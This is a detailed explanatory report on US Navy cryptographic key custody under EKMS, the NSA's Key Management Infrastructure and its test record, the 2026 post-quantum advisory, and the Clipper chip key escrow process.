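EKMS-1E replaced an April 2010 edition and seems to be the latest public edition. Some of its details have probably changed since. According to a handbook for commanding officers from the Naval Communications Security Material System (NCMS), the Navy's COMSEC office, the Navy was already moving accounts to KMI in 2017, and under the 2010 edition those accounts also had to follow a supplement. Inspectors who use the June 2026 checklist in STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026) also work from newer policies, including a 2021 Defense Department instruction.

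### Who runs an account

The commanding officer is ultimately responsible for every key the command holds and must personally sign the letters appointing an account manager and at least one alternate. A new commanding officer must sign new letters within 60 days.

A manager must be a US citizen and a permanent government employee, which rules out contractors. An enlisted manager must be at least a petty officer first class, or selected for promotion to that grade. A civilian must be at least GS-7 and an officer can hold any commissioned rank, but both need six months of service. An alternate can be one grade lower than the minimum for a manager. The manager and alternate each need a clearance at least as high as the most sensitive material the account may hold, although the commanding officer can let them start on an interim clearance. Interim clearances carry some risk, since late background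 investigations were one of the weaknesses in Walker's day.

Managers take a 15-day course. If the course is full, a new manager can start after a shorter qualification at the unit but must complete the course within 90 days, or 180 days for an alternate. The account must be the manager's primary duty, and a manager who is away for more than 60 days has to be replaced. The Navy does not limit how long someone can hold the post.

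The witness watches inventories and destruction. Witnesses need a clearance and some familiarity with the procedures but no formal qualification, and they can be contractors. Anyone who signs as a witness is as responsible as the manager for the accuracy of the report, and must see every item counted or destroyed. The second radioman on the USS Peoria failed to do this in 1984. An account may also have a clerk, who can act as a witness but is not allowed to know the safe combinations or operate the key processor.

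Several organizations outside the account limit what its manager can do. The controlling authority has to approve the account's need for a key, unless the key belongs to the standard set that the fleet issues to ships. Before shipping any material, the NSA and the issuing offices check that the account may hold material of that classification. The central office of record then compares its own list of the account's holdings with the manager's.

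At least once a quarter, the commanding officer must inspect the vault and the places where people use keys. He can delegate only two of the four inspections each year. He must also arrange for staff to report marked changes in a colleague's lifestyle, finances or discipline. Such a rule might have drawn attention to Walker, whose bar was losing money, but probably not to Whitworth, who was a model sailor.

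These checks do little for keys that a command generates and records itself. Outsiders may not learn how the command handled such a key until the next audit.

### Two-person integrity

Under the Navy's two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the protected material. They must keep each other and the material in constant view, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong.

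By 2017 the two-person rule covered only Top Secret keys. It applied to physical keys marked CRYPTO (the label for keys that protect real traffic), to fill devices holding readable Top Secret keys, and to equipment from which someone could extract such a key. It even covered an empty fill device in the same room as such equipment. Secret keys needed two people only if a senior command or local policy required it. This seems narrower than the rule the Navy introduced after Walker, which Dillon and colleagues described in 1992 as covering classified keys in general.

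When nobody is handling the keys, locks can take the place of people. A typical safe has one electronic lock that needs two combinations, and no one person may know, change or test both. An account with only a manager and one alternate therefore can't open its safe while either is on leave, so the Navy strongly recommends two more alternates for a Top Secret account, for a total of four people. For equipment in use, a command can fit a cage or metal bars with two locks, or point a camera at the equipment and have someone watch the screen constantly.

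The written copies of the combinations are a possible weak point. The account keeps them for emergencies, each wrapped in aluminium foil, sealed in its own envelope and stored away from the safe it opens. But the envelopes for A and B may be stored together in another safe that has a single lock, so someone with access to that safe could take both combinations. Doing so would break the seals, which the next inspection should reveal, but the Navy requires these inspections only monthly.

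There are also several exceptions:

- Marine tactical units, special warfare units, construction battalions and bomb disposal teams are exempt while they are in the field or on a tactical exercise.
- An admiral's communications staff are exempt when they deploy away from their main headquarters.
- Two people must stay with a loaded fill device as far as the edge of the flight line, but one person can load the keys into the aircraft.
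- A ship that receives a new traffic key by over-the-air rekeying doesn't need a second person, because the receiving operator can't extract the key. It does need one when loading the key-encryption key beforehand.

Most of these exceptions apply where people and vaults are scarce, which was also the reason for the 1992 waivers. The Navy is stricter with places that produce keys, such as key distribution centres. These must be no-lone zones, where nobody may be in the room alone.

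### Accounting codes, storage and inventories

The organisation that produces an item gives it an accountability legend code, which sets the minimum level of tracking. The Navy uses five.

| Code | Type of item | How the system tracks it | Who receives the inventory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | By serial number, to the central office, from production to destruction | Central office |
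| 2 | Physical | By quantity, to the central office, from production to destruction | Central office |
| 4 | Physical | By quantity, at the account, after the first receipt | Kept at the account |
| 6 | Electronic | To the central office, from production to destruction | Central office |
| 7 | Electronic | At the account that generated it | Kept at the account |

The code is independent of the item's classification. An unclassified item can have code 1, while a Top Secret key that an account generates for itself will normally have code 7. The classification determines how the account stores the item and who may see it.

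On shore, the account must keep Top Secret keys in a vault or an approved safe with a high-security electronic lock. The rules for Secret and Confidential keys are looser. The account separates its material by classification and by whether it is in force, in reserve or superseded, so that in an emergency staff can destroy the most sensitive items first. A log on each safe records every opening and closing.

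Some of the rules make it harder to copy keys early or casually. A manager needs authorisation to give users a physical key more than 30 days before it takes effect, and nobody may bring a personal phone or camera into a secure communications room. The camera ban would have stopped Walker only if somebody had searched him.

Twice a year, for example in January and July, each account compares its records with the central office's and with what is in the safe. The central office sends a request, and the manager has 30 days to return an electronic list of everything the account holds. The central office's system then reports any mismatches. Meanwhile, the manager and a witness look at each physical item. The Navy tells managers to send the list before they finish the physical count, so the list can match the central record before anyone has confirmed that all the keys are there.

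The account has 90 days from the request to resolve the mismatches. The central office sends reminders at 30, 60 and 90 days. If an account misses the deadline, the Navy names it in a message to the fleet. Most accounts also run the electronic comparison every month.

The account counts everything again when the manager or the commanding officer changes. For electronic keys on the account's computer, counting means checking the software's list. An outgoing manager remains responsible for the material until the central office has reconciled the count, which discourages him from leaving a missing key for his successor to explain.

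### Destroying old keys

Users have to destroy a key within 12 hours of the end of its cryptoperiod. If a canister holds several copies of the same key, they destroy each copy except the last immediately after using it. When a space is closed for a holiday of more than 72 hours, they can wait until the next working day. Keys that the manager never issued can stay in the safe until five days after the end of the month. If the controlling authority replaces a key early because of a compromise, users generally have 12 hours after receiving the notice to destroy it.

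Two people destroy physical keys using NSA-approved methods. Shredding is enough for paper, but key tape, a blend of paper and plastic, has to be burned or disintegrated. The rules are looser for ships. A surface ship can shred the tape and scatter the pieces in its wake at least 12 nautical miles from land, if the captain thinks an enemy is unlikely to recover them. A submerged submarine packs the pieces into a weighted container and jettisons it.

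A manager can delete an electronic key from the account's computer without a witness, because the software records who did it. When users delete a key from a fill device, two of them confirm that it is gone before they sign the report. Someone also checks the device's log at least every six months.

If the computer fails and the manager restores it from a backup tape, all keys destroyed since the backup reappear, and the manager has to destroy them again. The original destruction report was accurate when the manager signed it, but after the restore it no longer matches what the account holds.

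### Audits

*EKMS 3E* (2017), from the Naval Communications Security Material System (NCMS), requires a formal audit of each EKMS or KMI account every 24 months. Either one of NCMS's 11 regional teams or the unit's superior command conducts the audit. To qualify, auditors take the account manager's course and a seminar, observe one audit and conduct two more under supervision. They repeat the seminar every three years.

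Between audits, the manager uses the auditors' checklist to assess the account every six months and inspects at least one group of users a month. A unit can also ask the auditors for an informal training visit, and NCMS pays for one in each audit cycle. The results of the visit normally go only to the unit and NCMS. This makes it easier for a manager to admit problems, but it also means a formal audit may find the account in better order than usual.

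The audits are only partly independent of the system they examine. NCMS publishes the Navy's COMSEC rules, keeps the central record and certifies the auditors. But it is separate from the ships and bases that hold the keys, so a captain can't simply overrule it.

### Incidents and the decision to replace a key

The Navy defines a COMSEC incident as an event that could jeopardise COMSEC material or the secure transmission of sensitive government information. An event counts as an incident even before anyone has investigated whether it did harm. Cryptographic incidents include using an expired key or faulty equipment. Personnel incidents include espionage, defection and the deliberate falsification of records. Physical incidents include loss, unauthorised copying, and leaving one person alone with a readable Top Secret key. A key missing from the safe counts as lost if there is no record of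 its transfer or destruction.

The deadline for the first report runs from the discovery of the incident:

- **24 hours** if the key is in force or will take effect within 15 days, if the incident involves nuclear command and control, or if there is evidence of espionage, theft, tampering or copying.
- **48 hours** if the key is superseded, in reserve for a contingency, or due to take effect more than 15 days later.
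- **72 hours** for anything else.

An investigation at the unit doesn't extend these deadlines. In wartime, a unit can skip the formal incident report for a lost key if the key will expire within 48 hours and nobody suspects espionage, but it must still report the loss to the controlling authority immediately by the fastest means available.

The Navy tells commands not to punish people for reporting an incident unless they caused it through wilful or gross neglect. This is sensible, because the people who caused an incident are often the only ones who know about it.

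Less serious lapses are called "practices dangerous to security". They include unsigned accounting reports, missed spot checks, missing logs of over-the-air rekeying and the late destruction of most electronic keys. The unit has 72 hours to document them, but most are not reported above the commanding officer. So the NSA may not learn that an account's controls are slipping until something more serious happens.

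When a physical incident involves a symmetric key, the controlling authority normally decides whether to replace the key. It must send its assessment to the NSA and NCMS within ten working days of the first report. The NSA evaluates cryptographic incidents, personnel incidents and suspected tampering. If a physical incident involves keys from several controlling authorities, the Navy's manual assigns the evaluation to NCMS in some cases and to the NSA in others. For an asymmetric key, the command authority makes a first assessment and sends the key's number to the NSA, which adds it to the compromised key list. A senior command can also require a final report on how the unit will prevent a repeat, but replacing the key doesn't have to wait for that report.

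The evaluator must choose between "compromise" and "no compromise" on the preponderance of the evidence. Read literally, this means a 40 per cent chance that someone copied the key counts as "no compromise". The Navy is more cautious about lost keys. It tells evaluators to treat a lost key as compromised, even if it turns up later, unless they can be sure it was secure the whole time.

### An unlocked safe on the USS Shellback

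The manual includes a sample report from a fictional ship, the USS Shellback, dated 30 September 2016. It concerns a Secret key, in force at the time, whose controlling authority is US Fleet Forces Command. Two radio operators with Top Secret clearances are on watch. During a spot check, someone finds that one of them has left the room and that the safe is shut but not locked, because nobody spun the dial. The log sheet and the operators' statements suggest that one person had access to the safe for about ten minutes.

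The ship first counts the contents of the safe. Nothing is missing, and only the segment in use is out of its protective canister. Because the key is in force, the ship has 24 hours to report to Fleet Forces Command for action, with copies to the NSA, NCMS and others.

The ship reports that the key was outside the required physical control, presumably because the safe was unlocked. The ten minutes when one person had sole access may not have broken the two-person rule, since the key is only Secret. With a Top Secret key, leaving one person with access would have been an incident in itself.

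Fleet Forces Command would probably rule "no compromise". The operator who stayed behind was cleared for the key and presumably used it at work, and a coded lock, an access list and a visitors' log controlled entry to the room. The manual also prints a closing message to the same ship that ends in "no compromise", but its dates don't match and it may concern a different incident.

The inventory supports this verdict less than it might seem to, because ten minutes is plenty of time to photograph the exposed segment without changing the count. The verdict therefore depends largely on trust in the operator. That is reasonable for a single lapse, but the same trust protected Walker.

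If Fleet Forces Command did suspect copying, it would have to act well before the ten-working-day deadline. If each segment lasts a day, the exposed one would expire long before then, so replacing it early would help only if done within hours. The later segments could stay in use if the canister showed no sign of tampering. Replacing a key can also disrupt communications, because every ship on the net has to change over together, and a ship that misses the order may lose contact with the rest.

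If both operators had left and an uncleared sailor had got into the room, the verdict would probably be "compromise" instead. He could have opened the safe and read the key with nobody watching, and under the Navy's guidance that opportunity is enough, even without evidence that he did.

The sample report also gives July 2013 as the date of the ship's last audit, more than three years earlier and past the 24-month limit. The date is probably left over from an older edition of the manual.

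### How often accounts break the rules

No reliable rate of violations appears to be public, and there seem to be no published figures for incidents per account or the share of accounts that fail an audit. At least some of the data exist. The NSA runs a national database of COMSEC incidents. NCMS enters the Navy's reports into it and sends the NSA an analysis of trends at least once a year. The formal audits must also produce many findings.

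The Navy's manual warns that out-of-date account addresses have led to missed shipments and loss of control over COMSEC material. It also claims that commanding officers' active involvement is the one common factor in preventing major lapses. It gives no numbers for either claim. The message naming delinquent accounts suggests that some accounts miss their inventory deadlines, but not how many.

Even the NSA's database would probably understate the problem. It relies largely on units to report themselves, omits lapses that stay with the commanding officer, and can't include copying that nobody noticed. A unit that reports many incidents might only be more honest than others. Audit results would be a better measure, because auditors examine every account whether or not it has reported anything. To be useful, the results would have to show how many accounts auditors examined in a given year,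 how many failed, and which rules they broke.

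## The Key Management Infrastructure, its design and test record

The Pentagon publishes test results for KMI, the system that replaced EKMS equipment at COMSEC accounts, though there are no public figures for how well those accounts follow the rules. The Defense Department made KMI a major IT programme in December 2004 and authorised its development in April 2007, according to its *2016 Major Automated Information System Annual Report* (2016). Planners chose to replace EKMS in increments after comparing that option with keeping it, modifying it, and a more radical redesign. Increment 2 gave the accounts new equipment and moved key ordering onto a network. Increment 3, which is still under way, extends the system and updates its hardware.

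DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has reported on KMI almost every year since 2011. Its reports are probably the best public evidence of how well KMI works, although most of its findings on security are classified.

### Core nodes and client nodes

KMI has core nodes at sites that the NSA operates and client nodes at COMSEC accounts around the world. The core nodes hold the databases, generate keys, route them to the accounts and run the websites where people order them. The first version of KMI had a single core site. The NSA later added a backup and tested it in 2015 by switching to it during live operations.

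DOT&E's fiscal year 2011 report, *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) Increment 2*, lists the equipment in an account's client node: an ordinary computer with a monitor, printer and barcode scanner; a KG-250 network encryptor; an Advanced Key Processor; two drives for reinitialising the processor; and ten user tokens. The whole system ran on nearly 1.2 million lines of contractor-written code.

The Advanced Key Processor does the job that the KOK-22A did in EKMS. It can generate keys without contacting a core node, which matters for submarines and remote units. The NSA designed the client to run by itself for six to nine months.

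An account manager who needs a key from the NSA logs in with a token and orders it on a core node's website. The client then downloads the key through an encrypted tunnel. The Defense Department calls this "pull" delivery. It required every product to arrive intact and exactly as ordered, and KMI met that requirement in its early tests.

In 2012 users could order both symmetric and asymmetric keys through KMI, but the asymmetric keys came from a facility outside it, presumably the Central Facility of the older EKMS. DOT&E accepted this as an interim solution because users could still do their jobs.

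### Tokens, roles and lists of compromised keys

A user token is a hardware device that identifies a person to KMI and shows which role they hold. It is a "Type 1" device, meaning the NSA has certified it to protect classified information. EKMS attached privileges to an account through a certificate, while KMI checks each user's role. This should make it easier to establish which person ordered a key, although it can't show whether they had a good reason.

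The account's people, tokens, client and key processor all need periodic re-verification. If someone misses one, service stops without warning. DOT&E found in 2015 that the re-verification requirement and enforced software updates prevented clients from running on their own for the planned six to nine months. It warned that the National Guard, the Army Reserve, remotely deployed units and submarines needed a solution before they could operate with KMI.

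This conflict is hard to avoid. Frequent re-verification presumably lets the NSA cut off a lost token or a dismissed manager quickly. But a client that can work alone for nine months may also keep working that long after the NSA wants it to stop.

KMI also issues public-key certificates to managers, users and devices. It publishes lists of revoked certificates and compromised keys. An archive keeps old certificates and lists so that people can still access information protected under those certificates.

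### Keys and software over the network

In EKMS, a centrally made key had to pass through an account before it reached a user. KMI can also deliver keys directly to some end equipment. The Department of Defense required Increment 2 to deliver keys to "KMI-aware" devices over the military's Secret network (SIPRNet), its unclassified network and the public internet. A connection to the Top Secret intelligence network was desirable but optional.

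This direct delivery is called over-the-network keying. It is most useful with benign fill, because then no one at the account can read the key as it travels to the end unit.

Older equipment may still need someone with a fill device. The 2017 software followed NSA specifications that let commercial developers build new KMI-aware devices, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2017 report, *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) Increment 2*. The testers had to assess some of the new functions with developer-supplied emulators because the real equipment wasn't ready.

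KMI delivers keys and software, including security updates for its own clients. An attacker who could insert false software into this channel would pose much the same risk as someone who had stolen a firmware signing key. The NSA presumably signs the software to prevent such an attack.

### The availability requirement

Operational availability is the share of time a system is working:

A = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

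KMI had to reach an availability of at least 0.9980, with a goal of 0.9999. Over a year, the minimum allows about 17.5 hours of downtime and the goal about 53 minutes. Interruptions in outside communications don't count as downtime, so an account could lose contact with the core nodes for longer than this without KMI missing its target.

The Defense Department recorded that KMI met the minimum in the 2012 test, which lasted 33 days. A minimum of 99.8 per cent allows about 95 minutes of downtime in that period. A test this short provides little evidence about rare failures such as a long power cut, and the next test exposed a weakness in the backup power supply.

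### The first tests, 2011 to 2013

The Joint Interoperability Test Command (JITC), a military test organisation, runs the KMI tests, and DOT&E judges the results. DOT&E calls a system "operationally effective" if typical users can carry out their missions with it. A system is "operationally suitable" if the services can keep it running, which depends on reliability, training, spare parts and support. DOT&E judges security separately.

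Before KMI's first operational assessment, in spring 2011, developmental tests had shown unstable software and unreliable tokens, but the NSA executive responsible certified the system as ready. JITC planned six weeks of realistic tasks for key management experts from the services to carry out. The programme office stopped the test after three weeks because the experts couldn't complete most of the tasks.

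Client nodes ran for an average of three hours between serious failures, against a target of 1,107 hours, or about 46 days. The testers completed roughly 30 per cent of the scenarios and recorded more than 200 high-priority deficiencies. New software versions arrived twice a week, and one meant to stop the constant reboots broke functions that had worked before.

In a second assessment that August and September, typical users worked with the system at their own sites. The software was much more stable, but one critical step, the transfer of an account's official records from EKMS to KMI, kept failing even after repeated fixes. The key processor was already more reliable than expected, and the users liked KMI better than EKMS. The Pentagon approved initial production in October 2011 on DOT&E's recommendation, though DOT&E also warned that KMI wasn't mature enough for full operational use.

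In January 2012 the programme breached its cost and schedule limits. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff declared it essential to national security, and the Pentagon recertified it to Congress.

The initial operational test ran from 9 July to 10 August 2012 at 17 sites across the United States. DOT&E judged KMI unsuitable because 5 per cent of the tokens failed, the help desk wasn't ready, and the NSA had no mature process for controlling software versions. It judged KMI "potentially" effective if the programme office could fix the problems with moving accounts from EKMS. Staff had to configure encryptors and network tunnels by hand, and their errors delayed many of the moves. DOT&E could not judge KMI's security until a red team had attacked the system to find its weaknesses.

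The token failures are surprising because the tokens had passed a laboratory test shortly before. The programme office had put 120 tokens through cycles of heat and vibration for a combined 86,000 hours. The result supported, with 80 per cent confidence, an average of 10,000 hours between failures. A token that reliable, used eight hours a day for the 25 working days of the field test, would have about a 2 per cent chance of failing. This comparison is rough because DOT&E doesn't give the actual hours of use, but the laboratory test may have missed the main causes of failure. DOT&E recommended new tests that include cutting and restoring the tokens' power and repeatedly plugging them in.

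JITC tested KMI again from 14 January to 1 February 2013, at 13 sites and the core facility. This time DOT&E found it effective, suitable and secure. The programme office had fixed most of the migration problems, and version control was now adequate.

The tokens had not improved, though, because the redesigned ones weren't ready for the test. The core site's uninterruptible power supply was too small for the main and redundant systems, which contributed to outages. The programme office expanded it that July, after the Pentagon's chief information officer had approved full production and deployment of this first version in June.

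### From the 2015 user tests to full deployment

The second stage of Increment 2 added support for the F-22 fighter, two satellite communications systems, benign fill, and NATO accounts. The NSA divided the stage into smaller releases called spins.

Sixty-nine users from the services and civilian agencies tested the first spin in April 2015 and again in July. They were satisfied with its functions and stability. Benign fill and the F-22 functions worked, but database problems disrupted software downloads, and support for one of the satellite systems still had some faults.

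The Army also found that 26 new tokens at its depot, 10.4 per cent of the batch, failed on first use. The programme office corrected the manufacturing process. The depot failure rate across both tests was 2.6 per cent (52 of 1,978 tokens).

The help desk was again short of experienced staff. DOT&E wrote that it had reported this shortage in 2012, 2013 and 2014, although its public summary for 2013 had called help desk support adequate. The testers and service representatives also complained of a growing backlog of serious faults, and the services asked the NSA to clear it before developing anything new. That October, DOT&E concluded that KMI was effective, with some problems, but unsuitable. The Pentagon still allowed a limited rollout in December, provided that the NSA and the services addressed the suitability problems.

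By October 2016 the Navy had moved 235 accounts to KMI, the Air Force 192, the Army 97 and the defence agencies 25, for a total of 549. The Pentagon had hoped to retire EKMS in 2017, but some Navy ships and Army users on the unclassified network needed it into 2018. Testing of the second spin was at least a year late, and JITC ran no operational tests of KMI in fiscal 2016.

After the user test of June and July 2017, DOT&E judged KMI effective and suitable for day-to-day use, but not suitable for the long term. The NSA didn't have enough staff, especially at the alternate site, to support the networks and users it planned to serve. The services had not finished stocking their regional warehouses with spares. The programme office was also pushing users and testers through four operational tests in 13 months, when two in a year would normally be a major effort. DOT&E wrote that the pace was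 exhausting them and recommended delaying the final test.

KMI failed its final test, which ran from April to June 2018. The new functions did not perform successfully, and one serious fault halted the planned transition of NATO accounts, so JITC couldn't fully test that part of the system. DOT&E withheld its verdicts on effectiveness, suitability and security until a retest. An assessment in autumn 2017 had already found 15 high-priority defects, and some were still in the software in March 2018.

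In March 2018 the Pentagon had also given the NSA's own acquisition executive the authority to approve KMI's major milestones. DOT&E continued to publish independent assessments, but the NSA now made the final decision on whether its system was ready.

The retest, due in early 2019, took place that May and June with a version of KMI that ran on Windows 10. DOT&E judged this version effective, suitable and secure. The installation scripts worked almost perfectly, and the services' help desks and training were good enough. Some Navy accounts and all NATO accounts still had trouble synchronising account data when they sent keys to accounts outside KMI, and software updates downloaded slowly.

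The NSA had temporarily added staff for the test, as it had in 2018, so the favourable result reflects a larger staff than KMI normally had.

The NSA authorised full deployment in November 2019, 31 months after the April 2017 target. The Pentagon had already included an extra year in that target when it restructured the programme in 2012. The NSA also seems to have delivered less than it once planned. DOT&E referred to four spins in 2016, but there were only three. In 2017 the programme office planned to drop some of the later requirements, including an interface to automate requests for symmetric keys. Work on that interface had resumed by 2023 as a separate effort.

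### Increment 3

The NSA's acquisition executive approved development of Increment 3 in November 2020. The original plan had eight releases, which would improve KMI and take over the work of the upper EKMS tiers. Most accounts date the start of development to July 2021, but DOT&E's latest report puts it in January 2021 without explaining the difference.

In April 2022 the programme office announced a six-month delay, which it blamed on late hardware deliveries and configuration problems. In January 2023 the NSA expanded the contract to cover more requirements in ten releases, and that September it approved a new baseline. The plan was then to decide on full deployment in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

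According to DOT&E's report for 2022, the first operational results were due in 2023. But the NSA first had to replace ageing hardware and software, and testing slipped into fiscal 2025. DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) attributes some of the delay to the NSA planning and testing Increment 3 at the same time as EKMS and two related projects.

JITC tested Release 0, the hardware and software refresh, from October 2024 to January 2025. Users could order, generate and transfer keys, so DOT&E judged the release effective except for over-the-network keying, which worked at first until an upgrade broke the connections. DOT&E judged the release unsuitable because of problems with support, training and maintenance. Users complained in particular about how the NSA tracked and handled their requests for help.

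A user acceptance test of Releases 1 to 7 followed in July and August 2025, and a reduced operational assessment in November. A fuller test of these releases was due in fiscal 2026. JITC had not yet tested cyber security, and a verdict on it was due the same year. Neither the test results nor the verdict seems to be public as of early December 2026. DOT&E's March 2026 report also dates the full deployment decision to fiscal 2027 "or later", which suggests another delay is possible.

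It has become less clear whether Increment 3 will replace the rest of EKMS. In 2020 and 2022, DOT&E wrote that the new releases would take over the delivery of keys from the upper tiers. By 2023, it said only that they would make KMI "transition capable" for that work, and its next two reports don't mention the goal. The NSA may have moved the work to another project, but EKMS could also outlast Increment 3.

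### What kept going wrong

The table below groups the problems in DOT&E's reports by fiscal year. It includes recommendations that DOT&E listed as unresolved.

| Problem | Fiscal years | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing and help desks | 2012, 2015–2020, 2025 | The NSA's help desk had high turnover and didn't know the system well enough (2019) |
| Configuration management | 2012, 2015–2020, 2022–2024 | The test system didn't match the live one |
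| Software faults | 2011, 2012, 2015–2019, 2025 | Seven serious defects in one user test (2017) |
| Tokens | 2011–2013, 2015–2017 | Quality control in production still needed work (2017) |
| Migration from EKMS | 2011–2013, 2015, 2016, 2018 | Help desk staff didn't know the migration procedures (2015) |
| Training and documentation | 2011, 2012, 2016, 2017, 2025 | The training system was down for hours or days in each two-week class (2017) |

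Counting years is a crude measure, because a slow help desk counts as much as a software fault that stops a test. DOT&E also looked at different parts of KMI in different years, and some years had no operational testing. Even so, staffing and configuration problems clearly dominate the record. They persisted after KMI passed its 2019 test, and DOT&E was still reporting both a year after the software had stabilised.

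Configuration management means keeping track of which software and settings each machine has. KMI needed its core nodes to match each other, and the test system to match the live system. When the test system differed from the live one, a new release could pass its tests and then fail in service. The upgrade that broke over-the-network keying in Release 0 may be an example, though the public summary doesn't give the cause.

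Software faults caused the two worst test results, in 2011 and 2018, but they were generally easier to fix than a shortage of experienced database administrators. The programme office could send a new version of the software to the contractor's test site and test it again. A staff shortage takes longer to solve, and hiring extra people for a few weeks of testing only hides it.

None of the unclassified reports describes a broken algorithm, a predictable key generator or a leaked key. The Advanced Key Processor, the most sensitive equipment at an account, was among the most reliable parts of KMI from the start. The tokens often had hardware failures. A failed token can delay a key by locking out an authorised manager, but it doesn't give an outsider access.

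Two faults were more closely related to key custody. The July 2015 retest ended with one high-priority discrepancy in the inventory of keys and other products, and an accurate inventory is one of the main things an account needs from KMI. In 2017 the NSA lacked accurate procedures for installing the "universal" keys that KMI needed for asymmetric key orders. Judging by the public summaries, neither fault amounted to a compromise.

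These reports mention no cryptographic failures, but that is limited evidence that the cryptography is strong. DOT&E put the detailed security results in classified annexes and would be unlikely to publish a serious weakness in a live system. Its finding of "secure" in 2013 and 2019 is still meaningful, because it withheld that finding in 2012 and 2018. But outsiders can't tell how skilled the attackers in the tests were, or whether anyone examined what an NSA insider could do. Staffing, configuration and software probably caused most of the publicly known delays, but the public record isn't enough to determine how strong the cryptography is.

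### The December 2026 call for post-quantum cryptography

At the start of December 2026, the NSA (2026) advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. The advice came weeks before a 1 January deadline under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's set of approved quantum-resistant algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat.

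*NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. This could matter a great deal for KMI because it sends keys over networks. Suppose KMI and a recipient agree on a key using an older public-key method, and KMI uses that key to encrypt a symmetric traffic key T. An adversary who records both the delivery of T and the traffic can store them for years. If he later breaks the public-key method, he can recover T and read everything encrypted with it, even if the traffic cipher is still secure. If a courier had carried T on a fill device, the adversary would have had no key delivery to record from the network. Whether KMI's deliveries are exposed in this way depends on NSA algorithms whose details aren't public.

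KMI will also have to supply many of the new keys. Quantum Computing Report's *Department of War Unveils Enterprise Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* describes the department's plan to protect its networks by 2031, in which modules that receive keys from KMI are one of the approved options. The plan phases out commercial systems that rely on pre-shared symmetric keys and requires post-quantum asymmetric methods for establishing keys. That probably means more orders for asymmetric keys, which KMI had trouble with in 2012 and 2017.

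The first of the six steps in the NSA's advisory is to inventory the cryptography in use, according to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). KMI's records should help with this for the keys it issues centrally, but probably less for keys that accounts generate themselves, because the central office of record doesn't normally track those.

KMI's own certificates, tokens and key processors also all use cryptography that may need replacing, and the NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. If a token or key processor can accept new algorithms through a software update, the NSA could deliver the update over KMI itself. Otherwise, the NSA would have to replace hardware at accounts around the world.

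DOT&E's reports on Increment 3 don't list post-quantum algorithms among its requirements, though they say KMI supports the wider modernisation of military cryptography. The NSA may already have included them in one of the ten releases. If it has to add them now, the full deployment decision will probably slip again. When the NSA last expanded the requirements, in January 2023, it had to set a new schedule within eight months.

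## How keys were loaded into Clipper chips and military GPS receivers

EKMS and KMI mostly supply keys for equipment that the US government and its allies own. In 1993 the government also began to hold a secret for each copy of a commercial chip, the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Each copy contained its own device key, and two federal agencies kept the information police would need to reconstruct it, an arrangement known as key escrow. By March 1994 the agencies held keys for 17,000 chips, as Oldehoeft reported in *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption* (1994). But only one product ever used the chip, and it was defunct by 1996, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*.

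### Encryption that police could read

The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) traces it to a device that AT&T, Blaze's employer at the time, had announced the year before. The device plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES, then the standard civilian cipher. The government worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to switch to it, partly because the government promised to buy many units of the new model.

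The Clipper chip used Skipjack, an NSA cipher with 80-bit keys (DES had 56-bit keys). The NSA kept Skipjack secret so nobody could build a version without the escrow feature. In February 1994 the government adopted the escrow system as a voluntary standard for sensitive but unclassified calls.

The fullest public account of the escrow system is Denning and Smid's *Key Escrowing Today*. Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST, and Denning had reviewed the classified technology as an outside expert. They describe the safeguards in detail but say they are not assessing how well the safeguards work.

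Two Clipper phones first agreed on a temporary session key, KS, which encrypted the call in both directions. Each chip also held three permanent values: a 32-bit serial number (UID), an 80-bit device key (KU), and a family key (KF) that all compatible chips shared. At the start of the call, each chip sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field":

LEAF = E(KF, [E(KU, KS), UID, EA])

The last item, EA, was a 16-bit checksum meant to detect tampering. Police with the family key could decrypt the field and read the serial number. To recover the session key and decrypt the call, they also needed that chip's device key.

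### A programming session

The two escrow agents were NIST and a division of the Treasury Department. Before each session, an officer from each agent used a PC and a smart card to generate two random values: a seed, which would help create the device keys, and a "key number", which would help encrypt the escrowed parts. The software mixed in what the officer typed, the timing of the keystrokes and the time of day. The officers saved these values on floppy disks, sealed the disks in numbered tamper-evident packages, and locked them in safes that took two people to open.

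Officers from both agents then carried their disks to a secure room built to the standard for the most sensitive intelligence. At least one officer from each agent had to be there throughout. If either of them needed to step out, everybody left, and it took both officers to unlock the room again. A facility operator ran the equipment, and the session went as follows:

1. The operator took the two parts of the family key from a locked box inside the safe, and a workstation combined them to make KF.
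2. The officers loaded their key numbers, which the workstation combined into an encryption key, KCK.
3. The officers loaded their seeds and typed some arbitrary characters. From these the workstation generated two random 80-bit values for each chip. One was the device key KU and the other was its first part, KC1.
4. The workstation calculated the second part, KC2, from KU and KC1, and encrypted both parts with KCK.
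5. A programming machine wrote KU, KF and the serial number onto the chip, which then locked permanently. The workstation saved the encrypted first parts on four floppy disks for one agent, and the encrypted second parts on four disks for the other.

The machine could program about 120 chips an hour, so 17,000 chips would take roughly 142 hours, with officers from both agents watching the whole time.

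Afterwards the officers recorded the range of serial numbers, ran a program to erase the key data from the workstation, and locked its hard disks in the safe. Each agent sent two officers home with two copies each. On arrival, the officers checked each other's packages for tampering and put two copies in each of two safes, so that a fire at one site would not destroy every copy.

### Splitting a key with exclusive-or

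The workstation split each device key with an operation called exclusive-or, or XOR (written ⊕). It compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Take a device key of only four bits, KU = 1011, and a random first part, KC1 = 0110. The second part is

KC2 = KU ⊕ KC1 = 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

Combining the two parts gives back the key, because 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011.

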